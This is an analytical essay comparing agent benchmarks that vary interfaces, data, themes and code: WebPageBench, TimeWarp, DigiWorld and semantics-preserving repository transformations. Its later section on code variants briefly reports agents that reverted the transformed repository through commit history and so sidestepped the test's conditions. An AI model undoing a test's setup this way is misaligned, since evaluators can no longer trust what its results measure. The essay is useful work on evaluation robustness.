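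In one of the rail tasks, the agent has to find a train from Moscow to St Petersburg on October 4, 2026. By default, the site has a pop-up calendar with the right month already open, so the agent can select the date with one click. The variant replaces the calendar with the browser's own date field, where the agent must type the date in the format the field requires. The two task files have the same instruction and success conditions, and differ only in the name of the interface profile.

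The checker needs no change because both controls write the same typed event to a log. A typed event is a record with a name, such as `select_date`, and a fixed set of parameters, such as the chosen date. The hotel site has four ways to set the number of guests, including a row of buttons and a drop-down list, and they all produce a `bench_hotel_select_guests` event with the number of rooms and guests. Each task lists the events it requires, and the checker looks for them in the log. The agent passes if all the conditions hold.

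This works only if every version of a control records the same values. If the typed date field stored October 4 as April 10, a correct agent would fail. Emelyanov's team automatically tests the structure, page routes and interface profiles in all the task files, but a wrong value inside an event could still go undetected.

The log also contains steps that the final state may not show, but most conditions hold if any event in the log matches. An agent that selected October 4 and then changed the date to October 5 would still satisfy a condition that requires October 4, although another condition might catch the mistake. For quantities, the checker uses the last event, so an agent that adds two units and then a third fails a task that requires two. Unlike OpenApps, WebPageBench does not compare the whole state with a target, so an agent that put an extra book in the basket could pass unless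 the task had a condition that ruled it out.

### 87 variants of 25 tasks

People wrote 65 canonical tasks. A program then copied 25 of them (the donors) with different interface profiles to make 87 variants, for a total of 152 tasks. The profile settings are eight kinds of control and the colour theme, with 33 options in all.

Emelyanov and colleagues count 82 variants as changing exactly one control. The other five change three controls that share a screen in the document cabinet. But 12 of the 82 only switch to a dark theme, so 70 have a single new control. Half of these 70 appear to come from five hotel searches that differ only in the city and the guests. The variants allow a detailed comparison of hotel controls but add much less variety than one would expect from their number.

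To measure how much a control matters, Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap for each agent set-up h and setting w:

Δ(h, w) = S_h(D_w) − S_h(V_w)

Here D_w is the set of donors that have a variant with a different option for w, V_w is the set of those variants, and S_h is the share of tasks that the agent completes. If an agent completes 80% of the donors with a pop-up calendar and 60% of the variants with other date controls, the gap is 20 percentage points.

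The formula can give a gap even when the control has no effect, because some donors have more variants than others. Suppose five hotel tasks have three date variants each and five rail tasks have two each. An agent that always completes the rail tasks and never the hotel tasks scores 5/10 = 50% on the donors but 10/25 = 40% on the variants. The gap is 10 points, although changing the date control did not affect the result of any task. Averaging the scores of each donor's variants before subtracting would remove this error.

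Nobody has published a sensitivity gap from the benchmark. The leaderboard lists 24 combinations of a model and an agent program, each run once on all 152 tasks, and the published scores combine results on donors and variants. The best combination, Gemini 3.8 Flash with the program OpenManus, completed 82.2% of the tasks, but that score doesn't show whether it has a large weakness with typed dates.

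*WARC-Bench* provides some evidence that agents struggle with interface controls. It tests them on 438 short interactions with archived web pages, such as choosing the right day in a date picker, and the best model completed 64.8%. But its tasks use different pages, so they can't isolate the effect of replacing one control with another. Even if agents scored differently on matched tasks, the cause would be unclear, because a new control can change the page layout and the number of actions as well as the way a date is entered.

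### Moving expired dates

Booking sites don't accept dates in the past, so a travel task with a fixed date stops working once that date passes. AndroidWorld avoids this by setting the phone's clock to the same day in 2023 for every run. WebPageBench keeps the real date, but before each run a program adds the same number of days to every date in the task's conditions, so that the earliest falls on the day of the run or later. The program then rewrites the dates in the instruction to match.

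For example, one hotel task has a check-in date of September 15, 2026, and a check-out date of September 20. If someone runs it on December 5, both dates move forward by 81 days, to December 5 and December 10. The stay is still five nights, and the instruction and the checker still match.

The new task may not be equally hard, though. Moving a stay across the end of a month could force the agent to turn a page in a pop-up calendar, while a typed date field would need no extra steps. Shifting the dates can therefore change the difference in difficulty between the two controls. Two models tested on different days may also not get quite the same task. A fair comparison should run the donor and its variants on the same day, or record the offset and reuse it.

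### Larger redesigns in TimeWarp

A real redesign changes much more than one control. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) includes an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six front ends. A front end is the part of a website that runs in the visitor's browser. All six versions of a site share data and a server program, so the articles and products stay the same when the design changes.

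Five of the six versions imitate different periods of web design, and the sixth is a plain interface for comparison. Ishmam and Marino picked the periods using the Web Design Museum, an online collection of old pages, and recreated the pages from snapshots in the Internet Archive. They had no archived article pages for the 2001 encyclopedia, so they designed one in the style of the main page. Coding agents wrote part of the front-end code, which the two researchers reviewed. The oldest versions use older HTML.

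The versions differ in how they work as well as how they look. The oldest version of the encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and finds only exact titles, whereas the newest suggests titles as the agent types. On one version of the news site, the agent must click an icon before the search box appears. A recent version of the shop has pop-up advertisements.

The goals and checkers are the same for all six versions. In most tasks, the agent answers a question and a program compares its answer with a stored one. When an agent orders a product, the shop displays a confirmation code calculated from the product and the selected option, so the correct code doesn't depend on the design. The 231 goals in six versions give 1,386 tasks, and the 618 tasks from 103 of those goals form the test set.

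Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that reads text and images, completed between 2.6% and 21.4% of the test tasks when it used screenshots with numbered labels on the page elements, and between 20.4% and 27.8% when it read the HTML instead. Each score comes from 309 attempts, so chance can't explain the wide range with screenshots.

People completed 97.1% of the tasks in every version, which Ishmam and Marino take as evidence that the versions are equally hard. But the participants first tried each task in only one version and then repeated a selection of tasks in all six. Success rates also don't measure extra effort, such as scrolling through a long article that has no table of contents.

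Ishmam and Marino also calculate a flip rate, the share of goals that an agent achieves in at least one version and misses in at least one other. For an untrained Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, it was 75%. Random variation between runs could produce the same rate, so it isn't strong evidence that the redesigns caused failures. The model completed 20.4% of tasks overall, and if it had that chance of success on every goal in each of the six versions, the expected flip rate would be 1 − 0.796⁶ − 0.204⁶, or 75%. Repeating each goal several times in one version would show how many flips occur without any redesign.

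### The price of control

Configurable apps take a lot of work to build, but making variants of them takes little. Once a WebPageBench site has a new date control, every suitable task on that site can be copied to use it. In TimeWarp, each new design takes a lot of work, and Ishmam and Marino estimate that a site with six versions takes about six times as much work to create as a site in an ordinary web benchmark. Sharing data between the versions does save storage, since WebArena's copy of Wikipedia takes up 89 GB and six complete copies would need more than 500 GB.

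Small apps also need few computing resources. An OpenApps instance uses less than 10 MB of memory and no phone emulator, so one ordinary computer can run many at once. The model still costs money to use. On WebPageBench, a full run of the 152 tasks cost between $3.04 and $76.08 for the combinations with a published price.

These apps lack much of the mess of the real web. In *WebForge*, Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) criticised controlled environments for being unrealistically "clean", without pop-ups, cookie dialogs or network delays. Developers can add some of these nuisances, as OpenApps and TimeWarp do with pop-ups, but they have to think of each one and build it. WebPageBench has no real payments or defences against bots, and the tasks in OpenApps are far shorter than most office work.

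More realistic pages are harder to control. Archived pages keep the details of the original site, but an archive usually contains only the pages and states someone recorded. Ishmam and Marino rejected the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine as a test environment because agents would run into errors on any page it had not saved. Injecting faults into existing websites keeps more of the original complexity, but does not usually allow a researcher to replace one working control with another.

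A small artificial site is better for finding out whether typed dates confuse an agent, because everything else can stay the same. Its results can't show how often the agent will fail on real travel sites, since that would require knowing how common each control is and testing the agent on pages with the usual clutter. The three systems supply the variations, but only the small OpenApps test with popular fonts, colours and languages used variations selected by how often people see them on the web.

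## Checking millions of configurations: DigiWorld

DigiWorld varies four settings independently, whereas OpenApps and WebPageBench mostly change one at a time. One attempt in DigiWorld can therefore combine a new payee, a longer contact list, a dark theme and an unusual starting screen. There are too many combinations to check by hand, so D'Oro and colleagues wrote programs that discard broken ones before any agent runs.

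They designed DigiWorld around five principles, which they call PRISM:

- **P**rivileged verification: the success checker reads the app's internal data instead of judging from screenshots.
- **R**ealistic environments: the apps look and behave like real products.
- **I**ntegrity-checked configurations: a program confirms that each task is possible, fits the data and isn't already done.
- **S**andboxed execution: the apps need no outside services and can return to exactly the same state.
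- **M**ultifactorial variability: several aspects of the environment vary independently.

According to DigiWorld's own ratings, none of ten other benchmarks fully meets all five criteria. OpenApps, for example, varies enough but has no separate check of its configurations.

### Where 3.2 million comes from

DigiWorld has 15 hand-built Android apps, including a wallet, a bank, an email client, three shops and a smart-home controller. Each app keeps its data in a local database and its screen state in a separate file, and has its own theme system. A program can therefore replace an app's data, screen state or theme without changing the other two.

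DigiWorld has 387 task templates, which D'Oro's team calls scenarios. In 237 of them the agent has to change something, and in the other 150 it has to find information. Each app has about ten data profiles (complete databases for different users), ten themes and ten starting states.

Multiplying 387 by 10 × 10 × 10 gives only 387,000. The rest of the total comes from filling the templates with different values, such as "Send $50 to Alice" and "Send $200 to Bob", which gives the scenarios more than 4,300 instances. Multiplying 4,300 by 1,000 gives 4.3 million. The published figure is 3.2 million, which suggests that the checks removed about a quarter of the combinations, although this is a rough estimate because each factor of ten is approximate.

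The checks run on about 43,000 pairs of an instance and a data profile. Combining the pairs that pass with themes and starting states then gives about 100 times as many configurations. Checking only the pairs saves a lot of work, and a theme can't change a wallet balance. But the checks wouldn't catch a theme that made a button unreadable.

### A money transfer in three checks

Take the instance "Send $200 to Bob" and three invented data profiles:

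| Profile | Wallet balance | Is Bob a contact? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120 | Yes | Rejected, too little money |
| B | $900 | No | Rejected, no payee |
| C | $900 | Yes | Kept |

**Coherence.** Many tasks need their own data, which D'Oro and colleagues call mock data. A transfer task might add an earlier payment to the user's history. That payment needs a user ID and a plausible date, which differ between profiles, so the task's author writes placeholders. A program replaces `{{current_user_id}}` with the ID in the profile's database. For `{{middle_transaction_time}}`, it sorts the existing transactions and picks a time midway through them, so the new record doesn't stand out at the top of the list. It replaces `{{safe_amount}}` with an amount below the wallet balance. The coherence check resolves the placeholders against every profile to make sure the added records refer to things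 that exist.

**Feasibility.** The next program tests whether the profile has what the task needs. Authors can use four types of constraint:

| Constraint | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| EntityExists | At least n rows in a table | Bob is in the contact list |
| DataVolume | At least n rows that meet several conditions | The user has two completed transactions |
| Balance | A number reaches a threshold, which can depend on the task's values | The wallet holds at least $200 |
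| MaxCount | At most n rows | There is room for another saved address |

An author may write a placeholder and forget the matching constraint, so the program adds some constraints itself. If the mock data for a smart-home task contains `{{first_room_id}}`, the program requires the profile to have at least one room.

Each instance ends up with a list of compatible profiles. "Send $50 to Bob" would be compatible with both profile A and profile C, so small transfers can run with poorer users than large transfers can. A comparison of small and large transfers should therefore use only the profiles compatible with both.

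**Triviality.** Finally, a program runs the success checker on the initial state and discards the profile if the checker passes. If the task is to turn off the bedroom light and the light is already off, an agent could succeed by doing nothing. This filter matters most for tasks that specify a final condition, because a checker that requires a change, such as a new payment, can't pass on the initial state.

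In a 2026 talk, D'Oro compared the whole system to a compiler. It takes a template, a checker, mock data and a base state, and either produces a valid configuration or rejects the combination. He said that coding agents can write more themes and profiles, but that verifying that the combinations work is harder.

None of the three checks carries out the task. The generator for τ²-bench applies a stored solution and confirms that it works, whereas DigiWorld treats a task as possible if all the listed constraints hold. If the wallet app had a daily transfer limit that no constraint mentioned, an impossible task could pass the checks. EntityExists would also accept a profile with two contacts called Alice, since it sets only a minimum number of matches.

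### Comparing the database before and after

At the start of a run, a program copies the chosen database and screen state to an Android emulator and adds the mock data. The before-and-after comparison uses queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. For the transfer, a simplified query might be:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM payments
WHERE recipient = 'Bob' AND amount = 200;
```

If the user paid Bob $200 last month, the count is 1 before the run and should be 2 afterwards. This query would miss an extra payment to Carol unless the author added a condition to rule it out.

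When the task is a question, the checker reads the correct answer from whichever database is loaded and compares it with the agent's reply, allowing for different ways of writing numbers, dates and durations.

### The replay test

To test whether this variation prevents an agent from succeeding by repetition, D'Oro and colleagues built a blind script for DigiWorld, like the one for OSWorld, and another for MobileWorld, another phone benchmark, where the tasks never change. Each script is about 1 MB.

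| Benchmark | Source model | Its score | Replay script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

On DigiWorld, the script succeeded only at simple navigation, such as logging out or opening the contact list, where the right button is always in the same place. It failed almost completely on tasks that depended on the data, such as searching and filtering.

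A script can beat its own source because it gets to keep the best of several attempts. Suppose the source agent has probability p of completing a task in one attempt, and someone records k independent attempts. All k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Otherwise there is a success to replay, and in a completely fixed environment the same actions always produce the same result. The script's expected score on the task is therefore

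1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

This is also the definition of pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Averaging over the tasks gives the same equality for the whole benchmark. If p is 0.3 for every task, the agent scores 30%, but a script built from five attempts at each task would score 83%. With enough attempts, the script's score approaches 100% as long as the agent has a nonzero chance of success on each task.

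The difference between one attempt and several can be large. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran a coding agent repeatedly on the bug reports in SWE-bench Verified. It solved 34.4% of them on a single attempt, while pass@5 was 52.9%. For code, pass@k can be a sensible measure, because a developer can test five candidate programs and discard four. D'Oro and colleagues object to it for agents that operate apps, because a failed attempt may already have sent money to the wrong person.

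OSWorld can vary between runs, so a script that replays recorded solutions should score below pass@k. In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) replayed successful OSWorld runs and kept only those that succeeded three times in a row. About 70% of their samples from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed. The success rate of a single replay is therefore between 70%, if the rejected runs never work, and 89%, if every run is equally reliable (0.89³ ≈ 0.70). At the higher rate, a script with recordings for 80% of the tasks would score about 71%.

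The low score on DigiWorld is evidence only against blind repetition. *EchoPath* (Zhao, Shanmugham and colleagues, 2026) stored each click with an image of its target, then searched for that image on the current screen. It could also substitute new text, and it could ask a language model for help when it found no clear match. It recorded OSWorld tasks at one screen resolution and repeated them at another, completing 145 of 159. The median task used about 20,000 tokens when repeated, compared with about 572,000 the first time.

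A script like this might do better than 6.9% on DigiWorld, since it could find a button that had moved and type a new amount. New themes would make buttons harder to find because they change how the buttons look. Zhao and colleagues recommend their system for workplaces with stable themes and software versions.

### How 7,740 rollouts cover the configurations

Running every configuration once would take 3.2 million rollouts per model, so D'Oro's team sampled configurations instead. They calculate that 20 rollouts for each of 387 scenarios come to 7,740 per model, which takes a few hours when many emulators run in parallel. Those rollouts cover at most about 0.24% of the configurations.

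The DigiWorld paper is inconsistent about how the 20 rollouts were divided. The main text says 20 rollouts "per sampled configuration", which would mean one configuration per scenario if the total was 7,740. An appendix mentions three rollouts for each of about 19,500 configurations, counted across three models. That would be about 19,500 rollouts per model, or 2.5 times the stated total.

Each scenario most likely had about 20 configurations, with one rollout per configuration. That would explain why the same appendix reports a success rate of 0% for about 68% of the configurations and 100% for about 32%, since three rollouts each should have left some configurations with one or two successes. It would also mean that 19,500 configurations over three models is 6,500 rollouts per model, which is reasonably close to 7,740.

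Spreading the rollouts this way is sensible if the goal is an average over many conditions. But the result from one configuration can't show whether the agent failed because of the dark theme or by chance.

### The nested bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in a score. A program draws a new set of results at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. It does this many times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the confidence interval.

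Drawing individual rollouts as if they were all independent would ignore the structure of the benchmark. D'Oro and colleagues instead resample at three levels within each app:

1. They draw scenarios.
2. Within each scenario, they draw values separately for each kind of variation, such as themes and data profiles.
3. Within each configuration, they draw rollouts.

They then calculate a success rate for each app and average the 15 rates, so an app with 58 scenarios counts the same as one with 14. They don't resample the apps, because they chose these 15 deliberately. The interval therefore covers uncertainty about new tasks in these apps, but not about new apps.

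To test the method, they simulated agents whose true scores they knew and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true score. This proportion, called coverage, should be 95%.

| Levels resampled | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Rollouts | 17% |
| Rollouts and configurations | 56% |
| Rollouts, configurations and scenarios | 95% |

Scenarios add the most uncertainty to the overall score because some are much harder than others. The simulation had 15 apps with eight scenarios each, and the true success rates of scenarios within an app had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. This variation alone gives the overall score a standard error of about 25/√120, or 2.3 points. With 9,720 simulated rollouts, chance in the agent's actions contributes only about 0.5 points, so an interval that accounts only for that chance is far too narrow.

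The full method can also produce intervals that are wider than necessary. In another simulation, where all the scenarios in an app were equally hard, its intervals were 6.1 points wide and contained the true score every time. Leaving out the configuration level narrowed them to 2.4 points, and they still always contained the true score. With just three themes and three profiles per scenario, resampling often repeats the same few noisy results, which probably explains the extra width.

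The scenario figures also give a rough estimate of how much DigiWorld's variants add. The correlation between two attempts at the same scenario is the variance of the scenarios' success rates divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average rate. With a standard deviation of 0.25 and the simulation's average of 0.41, this is 0.0625/0.242, or about 0.26.

But 0.25 may be too low. The observed standard deviation was about 0.39, and D'Oro and colleagues reduced it to 0.25 to remove the effect of chance. They also say that each scenario's rate is an average of about 57 outcomes, in which case chance alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.065. Subtracting that variance from the observed variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.38, which gives a correlation of about 0.6.

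By the formula for correlated variants, 20 configurations of one scenario are then equivalent to 1.6 to 3.4 independent tasks. The 7,740 rollouts are equivalent to roughly 600 to 1,300 independent tasks, and running all 3.2 million configurations would raise the range only to about 650 to 1,500.

### Are agents really sensitive to themes?

To measure the effect of each kind of variation, D'Oro and colleagues compare configurations that differ in only one respect. For example, both might ask the agent to send Bob $200 with the same database and starting screen, one in a light theme and the other in a dark one. They subtract one success rate from the other, ignore the sign and average over all the pairs. They call this the mean absolute deviation:

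MAD = average of |p̂₁ − p̂₂|

Across the three models and four kinds of variation, the MAD ranged from 0.09 to 0.21. For Claude Opus 4.6, it averaged 0.19 for task values, 0.17 for data profiles, 0.16 for themes and 0.14 for starting states. In his talk, D'Oro took such results as evidence that most frontier models don't perform consistently when the theme or starting screen changes.

However, a MAD is above zero even if the theme has no effect. If an agent has a 50% chance of success in both themes and gets one attempt at each, exactly one attempt will succeed half the time. The expected MAD is then 0.5. More generally, with one attempt on each side, it is 2p(1 − p). The following table gives the MAD that chance alone would produce:

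| True success rate in both themes | 1 rollout each | 2 rollouts each | 3 rollouts each | 20 rollouts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

With 20 rollouts in every configuration, a MAD of 0.19 would therefore be good evidence of a real effect. But 7,740 rollouts would then cover only one configuration per scenario, so there would be no second configuration to compare it with.

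If each scenario instead had 20 random configurations, few pairs would differ in exactly one setting, and only about 60 pairs in the whole benchmark would differ only in theme. That is about four pairs per app, too few to produce the fine-grained values published for individual apps. Those values more likely come from a method that D'Oro and colleagues describe for a related chart, which averages a scenario's results for each theme over all the other settings and then compares the themes. With 20 rollouts and ten themes, each average would include about two rollouts.

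Claude's overall success rate was 45.7%, but many scenarios were much easier or harder than that, which reduces the effect of chance. If p is the success rate on a scenario, the average of p(1 − p) over scenarios equals p(1 − p) at the overall rate minus the variance between scenarios. With the standard deviation of 0.38, this is 0.248 − 0.144 = 0.104. The expected MAD from chance alone is then about 0.21 with one rollout on each side, and between 0.16 and 0.19 with two. Differences between apps would lower these figures slightly, while a standard deviation of 0.25 would raise them considerably.

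Claude's reported averages of 0.14 to 0.19 are therefore about what one would expect if themes, data and starting screens had no effect. The appendix on the simulations supports this. There, D'Oro and colleagues attribute almost all the variation between configurations of a scenario to chance, and estimate the standard deviation of the true effect at about 0.05. With that standard deviation, two configurations would differ by only 0.06 on average.

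Agents may still be sensitive to some themes. The dark theme in OpenApps caused a large drop in UI-TARS's performance, and an average over ten themes could hide a similar drop on one of them. Running each configuration twice unchanged, as de Zarzà's team did with its identity transformation, would measure how much of the MAD comes from chance.

Keeping the sign of the differences would also help, because random differences cancel out when averaged. If two themes each had two rollouts in all 387 scenarios, the average difference between them would have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A theme that lowered success by five points would be easy to detect, but one that raised it on some tasks and lowered it equally on others would not.

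## Program transformations of code repositories

A task in a coding benchmark such as SWE-bench starts with a code repository that contains a known bug. A program can rewrite the code without changing what it does, which gives a variant with the same bug and the same tests. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built a sampler that makes such changes at random across a whole repository.

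### Same behaviour, different code

Suppose a shop promises members free shipping on orders of $50 or more, but its code charges them at exactly $50:

```python
def shipping(total, member):
    if member and total > 50:
        return 0
    else:
        return 5
```

Two of the sampler's transformations turn this into:

```python
def shipping(total, member):
    if member:
        if 50 < total:
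            return 0
        else:
            return 5
    else:
        return 5
```

One version splits the `and` into nested conditions and copies the `else` branch to both levels. The other swaps the sides of the comparison. Both versions give the same result for every input, including the wrong result for a member's $50 order, and the same test can check a fix to either.

Mahmud and colleagues call a transformation semantics-preserving if, for every input, the new program returns the same value or raises the same exception, has the same external effects, and halts only if the original does. They can't try every input, so in practice they require every test in the project to give the same result as before.

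They use 14 transformations:

| Transformation | What it does |
|---|---|
| If-else switcher | Negates a condition and swaps its branches |
| And-condition splitter | Turns `if A and B` into nested conditions |
| Comparison swapper | Turns `a < b` into `b > a` |
| Double negation injector | Puts `not not` before a condition |
| For-loop rewriting | Steps through the items with an explicit iterator |
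| While-loop unrolling | Writes out one pass of the loop separately |
| Commutative operand permuter | Turns `a + b` into `b + a` |
| Local variable renamer | Replaces a variable's name with a synonym |
| String literal splitter | Turns `"timeout"` into `"time" + "out"` |
| If-true wrapper | Puts a block inside a condition that always holds |
| Try-except injector | Wraps a block in a handler that passes every error on |
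| Dead code injector | Adds a block that never runs |
| Dead string assignment | Adds an unused variable containing a phrase from the bug report |
| Dead method injection | Adds a method that does nothing, with a name from the bug report |

The last two create decoys, so an agent that searches the repository for a name in the bug report will find the fake method as well as the real one.

The main difficulty is deciding where each change is safe. For example, `a + b` equals `b + a` for numbers but not for strings, so the program swaps the operands only if it can infer that both have a suitable type. If it can't establish that a change is safe, it leaves the code alone.

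### How the sampler builds a variant

For each variant, the sampler makes four random choices:

1. It picks three of the 14 transformations.
2. For each one, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. It always includes the files that the gold patch (the developers' own fix) changes, and it never includes test files.
3. In each included file, it finds every site where the transformation is safe and changes 70% of them, rounding up.
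4. For a decoy transformation, it picks up to five keywords from a list that a language model has extracted from the bug report.

Suppose the comparison swapper is picked for a repository with 500 source files. If the probability drawn is 0.2, the swapper will change comparisons in about 100 files. If 0.9 is drawn for the next variant, it will change them in about 450.

Of the 364 possible sets of three transformations, 144 (40%) include at least one kind of decoy. The variable renamer appears in only 21% of variants.

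### What the settings control

Raising any of four settings makes the average variant differ more from the original: the number of transformations, the share of sites, the number of keywords and the number of files that can receive decoys. The last is ten plus the number of files in the gold patch.

The share of files cannot be set, because the sampler draws a new value each time. The settings also apply equally to all transformations, although a decoy method may mislead an agent far more than a swapped comparison. Rounding up weakens control further, since a 70% setting changes every suitable site in a file with three or fewer.

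The strength of a particular variant is therefore known only after the transformations have been applied. In the median task, they targeted 6.9% of source lines in SWE-bench Verified and 7.7% in SWE-bench Pro, not counting the lines they added.

Mahmud's team tested only one combination of settings because each combination takes 2,160 rollouts per agent. They chose the limits on decoys after seeing agents notice the odd code and restore the original repository, so there is a practical limit to how strong the transformations can be.

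### Keeping the tests and the gold patch usable

SWE-bench checks a solution with two groups of tests. One group fails on the buggy code and must pass after the fix, while the other already passes and must still pass. The sampler doesn't change these tests, and it renames only variables inside functions, so the functions and classes that the tests call keep their names.

The gold patch is a list of lines to remove and add, so it may not apply to a file whose lines have changed. The sampler avoids this by using the patch only to identify the relevant files. The variant remains solvable because an agent could undo the transformations and then write the original fix. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 found in the commit history that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and reverted it before finishing its fix. Such a run doesn't test whether the agent can work with the changed code.

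To validate the transformations, Mahmud and colleagues applied each one at every suitable site in three Python projects and ran about 43,000 tests, and no result changed. They did not run the tests on each variant, reasoning that a sequence of changes preserves behaviour if every step does. This is correct if each step is truly equivalent, but the tests covered only three projects and one transformation at a time.

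*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SchrodingerRepo, a system that checks each variant individually. It can reorder functions and have a language model rewrite the code near the bug. It keeps a variant only if the tests that passed before still pass and the bug's tests still fail. The second condition rules out rewrites that fix the bug by accident. After the agent finishes, SchrodingerRepo submits the difference between the final files and the original ones, so the standard tests can run on the original repository.

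### Where equivalence fails

Published transformations that are meant to preserve a program's behaviour often change it. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) examined 39 of them for C and C++, checking up to 20 transformed functions for each, and found errors in 23 of the transformations.

If a transformation renames the function `load_user`, a test that calls it by its old name fails for a reason unrelated to the bug. *Are AI Agents for Code Robust to Metamorphic Transformations?* (Drăgoi, 2026) solves this for Java repositories with two passes. The first renames classes, methods and variables in the buggy code and saves the new names. The second adds the benchmark's tests to the original code and applies the saved names to everything. The difference between the two results is a set of tests that uses the new names. A language model then updates the names in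 the bug report.

Some names still have to stay the same, such as those of classes mentioned in configuration files. Ordinary refactoring tools also miss cases. *Bugs in the Shadows* (2025) lists faults in the Python tool Rope, including one where renaming a class left references to the old name. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) reports 13 more bugs in Python refactoring tools, 12 of which the developers accepted.

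A program can use reflection to inspect its own structure. In Python, a function that returns `locals()` returns all its local variables, so adding even an unused variable changes the result. Mahmud's sampler doesn't add variables to such functions, and it doesn't add methods to classes that control their own list of attributes.

Splitting the string literal `"timeout"` doesn't change its value, but it will break a test that searches the source file for that word or expects an error on a particular line. The sampler's published conditions don't cover these cases.

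**Order of evaluation.** Python evaluates the left side of a comparison first, so `next(lines) < next(lines)` tests whether one line sorts before the line after it. Swapping the sides gives `next(lines) > next(lines)`, which tests whether the first line sorts after the second. The published rule for swapping comparisons excludes chains such as `a < b < c` but doesn't mention function calls.

Running the repository's tests on every variant would catch some of these errors, but only where the tests are thorough enough. The tests already run after every rollout, so this would roughly double the amount of testing.

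### A small drop in success

The experiment used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, all of which Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved. Mahmud and colleagues tested Opus, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B, each with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold provides only a command line, while OpenCode has separate tools for searching and editing and can call subagents.

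Each agent made 20 attempts at the original task and one at each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 rollouts. The following results are averages over the four models, with the success rates on variants calculated from the reported drops:

| Scaffold | Benchmark | Original | Variants | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Verified | 89.1% | 87.7% | 1.3 |
| OpenCode | Verified | 81.2% | 79.3% | 1.9 |
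| mini-SWE-agent | Pro | 76.4% | 74.5% | 1.9 |
| OpenCode | Pro | 79.3% | 75.7% | 3.7 |

Success rates fell by about 2.2 percentage points on average. The standard error from randomness in the agents' actions is at most about 0.6 points, so the variants were slightly harder for these agents. Success fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and in six of them the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. If the transformations had no effect, about one of the 16 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The intervals apply only to these 54 tasks, not to repository work in general.

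The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three of the 26 tasks account for about two-thirds of it. On one of them, from the chat program element-web, success fell by 50 points. But element-web is written mainly in TypeScript, and the transformations work only on Python files. They probably left the buggy code untouched, so the fall is more likely due to chance or an indirect effect than to difficulty reading transformed code. Without this task, the overall drop would be 5.0 points. There were also large gains on individual tasks, such as MiniMax's 55-point gain on a task from the plotting library seaborn.

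Mahmud and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the combination of model, scaffold and tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE-agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, while MiniMax lost 2.7 and 0.5 respectively. Each drop has a standard error of up to roughly 2 points, so a ranking of the models would change between experiments even if they were all equally robust. The difference between scaffolds may be real for Qwen but could easily be chance for MiniMax.

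The effect on cost is clearer. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, cost rose for all eight agents, by 4.0% to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE-agent.

A manual review of 20 runs found some ways the changes cause trouble. Opus searched for a keyword from a bug report and was distracted by decoy strings. Kimi attributed a failing test to a split string and submitted a wrong fix.

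### One attempt per variant

With a fixed number of rollouts, a researcher can try many variants once or fewer variants several times. Let R be the number of rollouts on one task's variants and K the number per variant. The variance of the estimated success rate is

(Kσ² + ν)/R

Here σ² is the variance of the true success rate between variants, and ν is the average variance due to chance in the agent's actions. The total is smallest when K = 1, because a new variant samples both sources of variation, while a repeated attempt samples only the chance in the agent's actions.

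If σ² = 0.05 and ν = 0.11 (invented values), twenty variants with one attempt each give a standard error of 8.9 points, while five variants with four attempts each give 12.4. But with only one attempt per variant, you can't tell which variants are hard.

### Reproducing effects without a seed

Mahmud and colleagues did not fix a random seed because, they argue, it would determine which 20 variants the sampler draws but not what the agent does with them. They say anyone repeating the study should instead draw 20 new variants per task with the same settings and look for the same effects. Setting the temperature to 0, which is meant to minimise randomness, would not make the agent's behaviour repeatable either. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs on SWE-bench Verified at that setting.

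Drawing new variants is a good way to test whether an effect extends beyond the original set, and developers can't tune an agent to variants that don't exist yet. However, a drop of 2 points with a standard error of 2 could easily disappear when the test is repeated, so only the largest effects can be confirmed this way.

Fixing the sampler's seed would also have been useful, because other researchers could then regenerate a variant that an agent failed and check whether its tests still worked. The study could also have tested every model on the same variants. Instead, each model had its own, and the model under test even supplied the keywords for the decoys.

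### Renaming the whole repository

SchrodingerRepo had much larger effects. With all its changes active, four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. Renaming files, classes and functions lowered scores the most in the three models for which Chen and colleagues tested each change separately. SchrodingerRepo leaves the real files unchanged and translates names whenever the agent reads a file or runs a command. A seed determines the new names.

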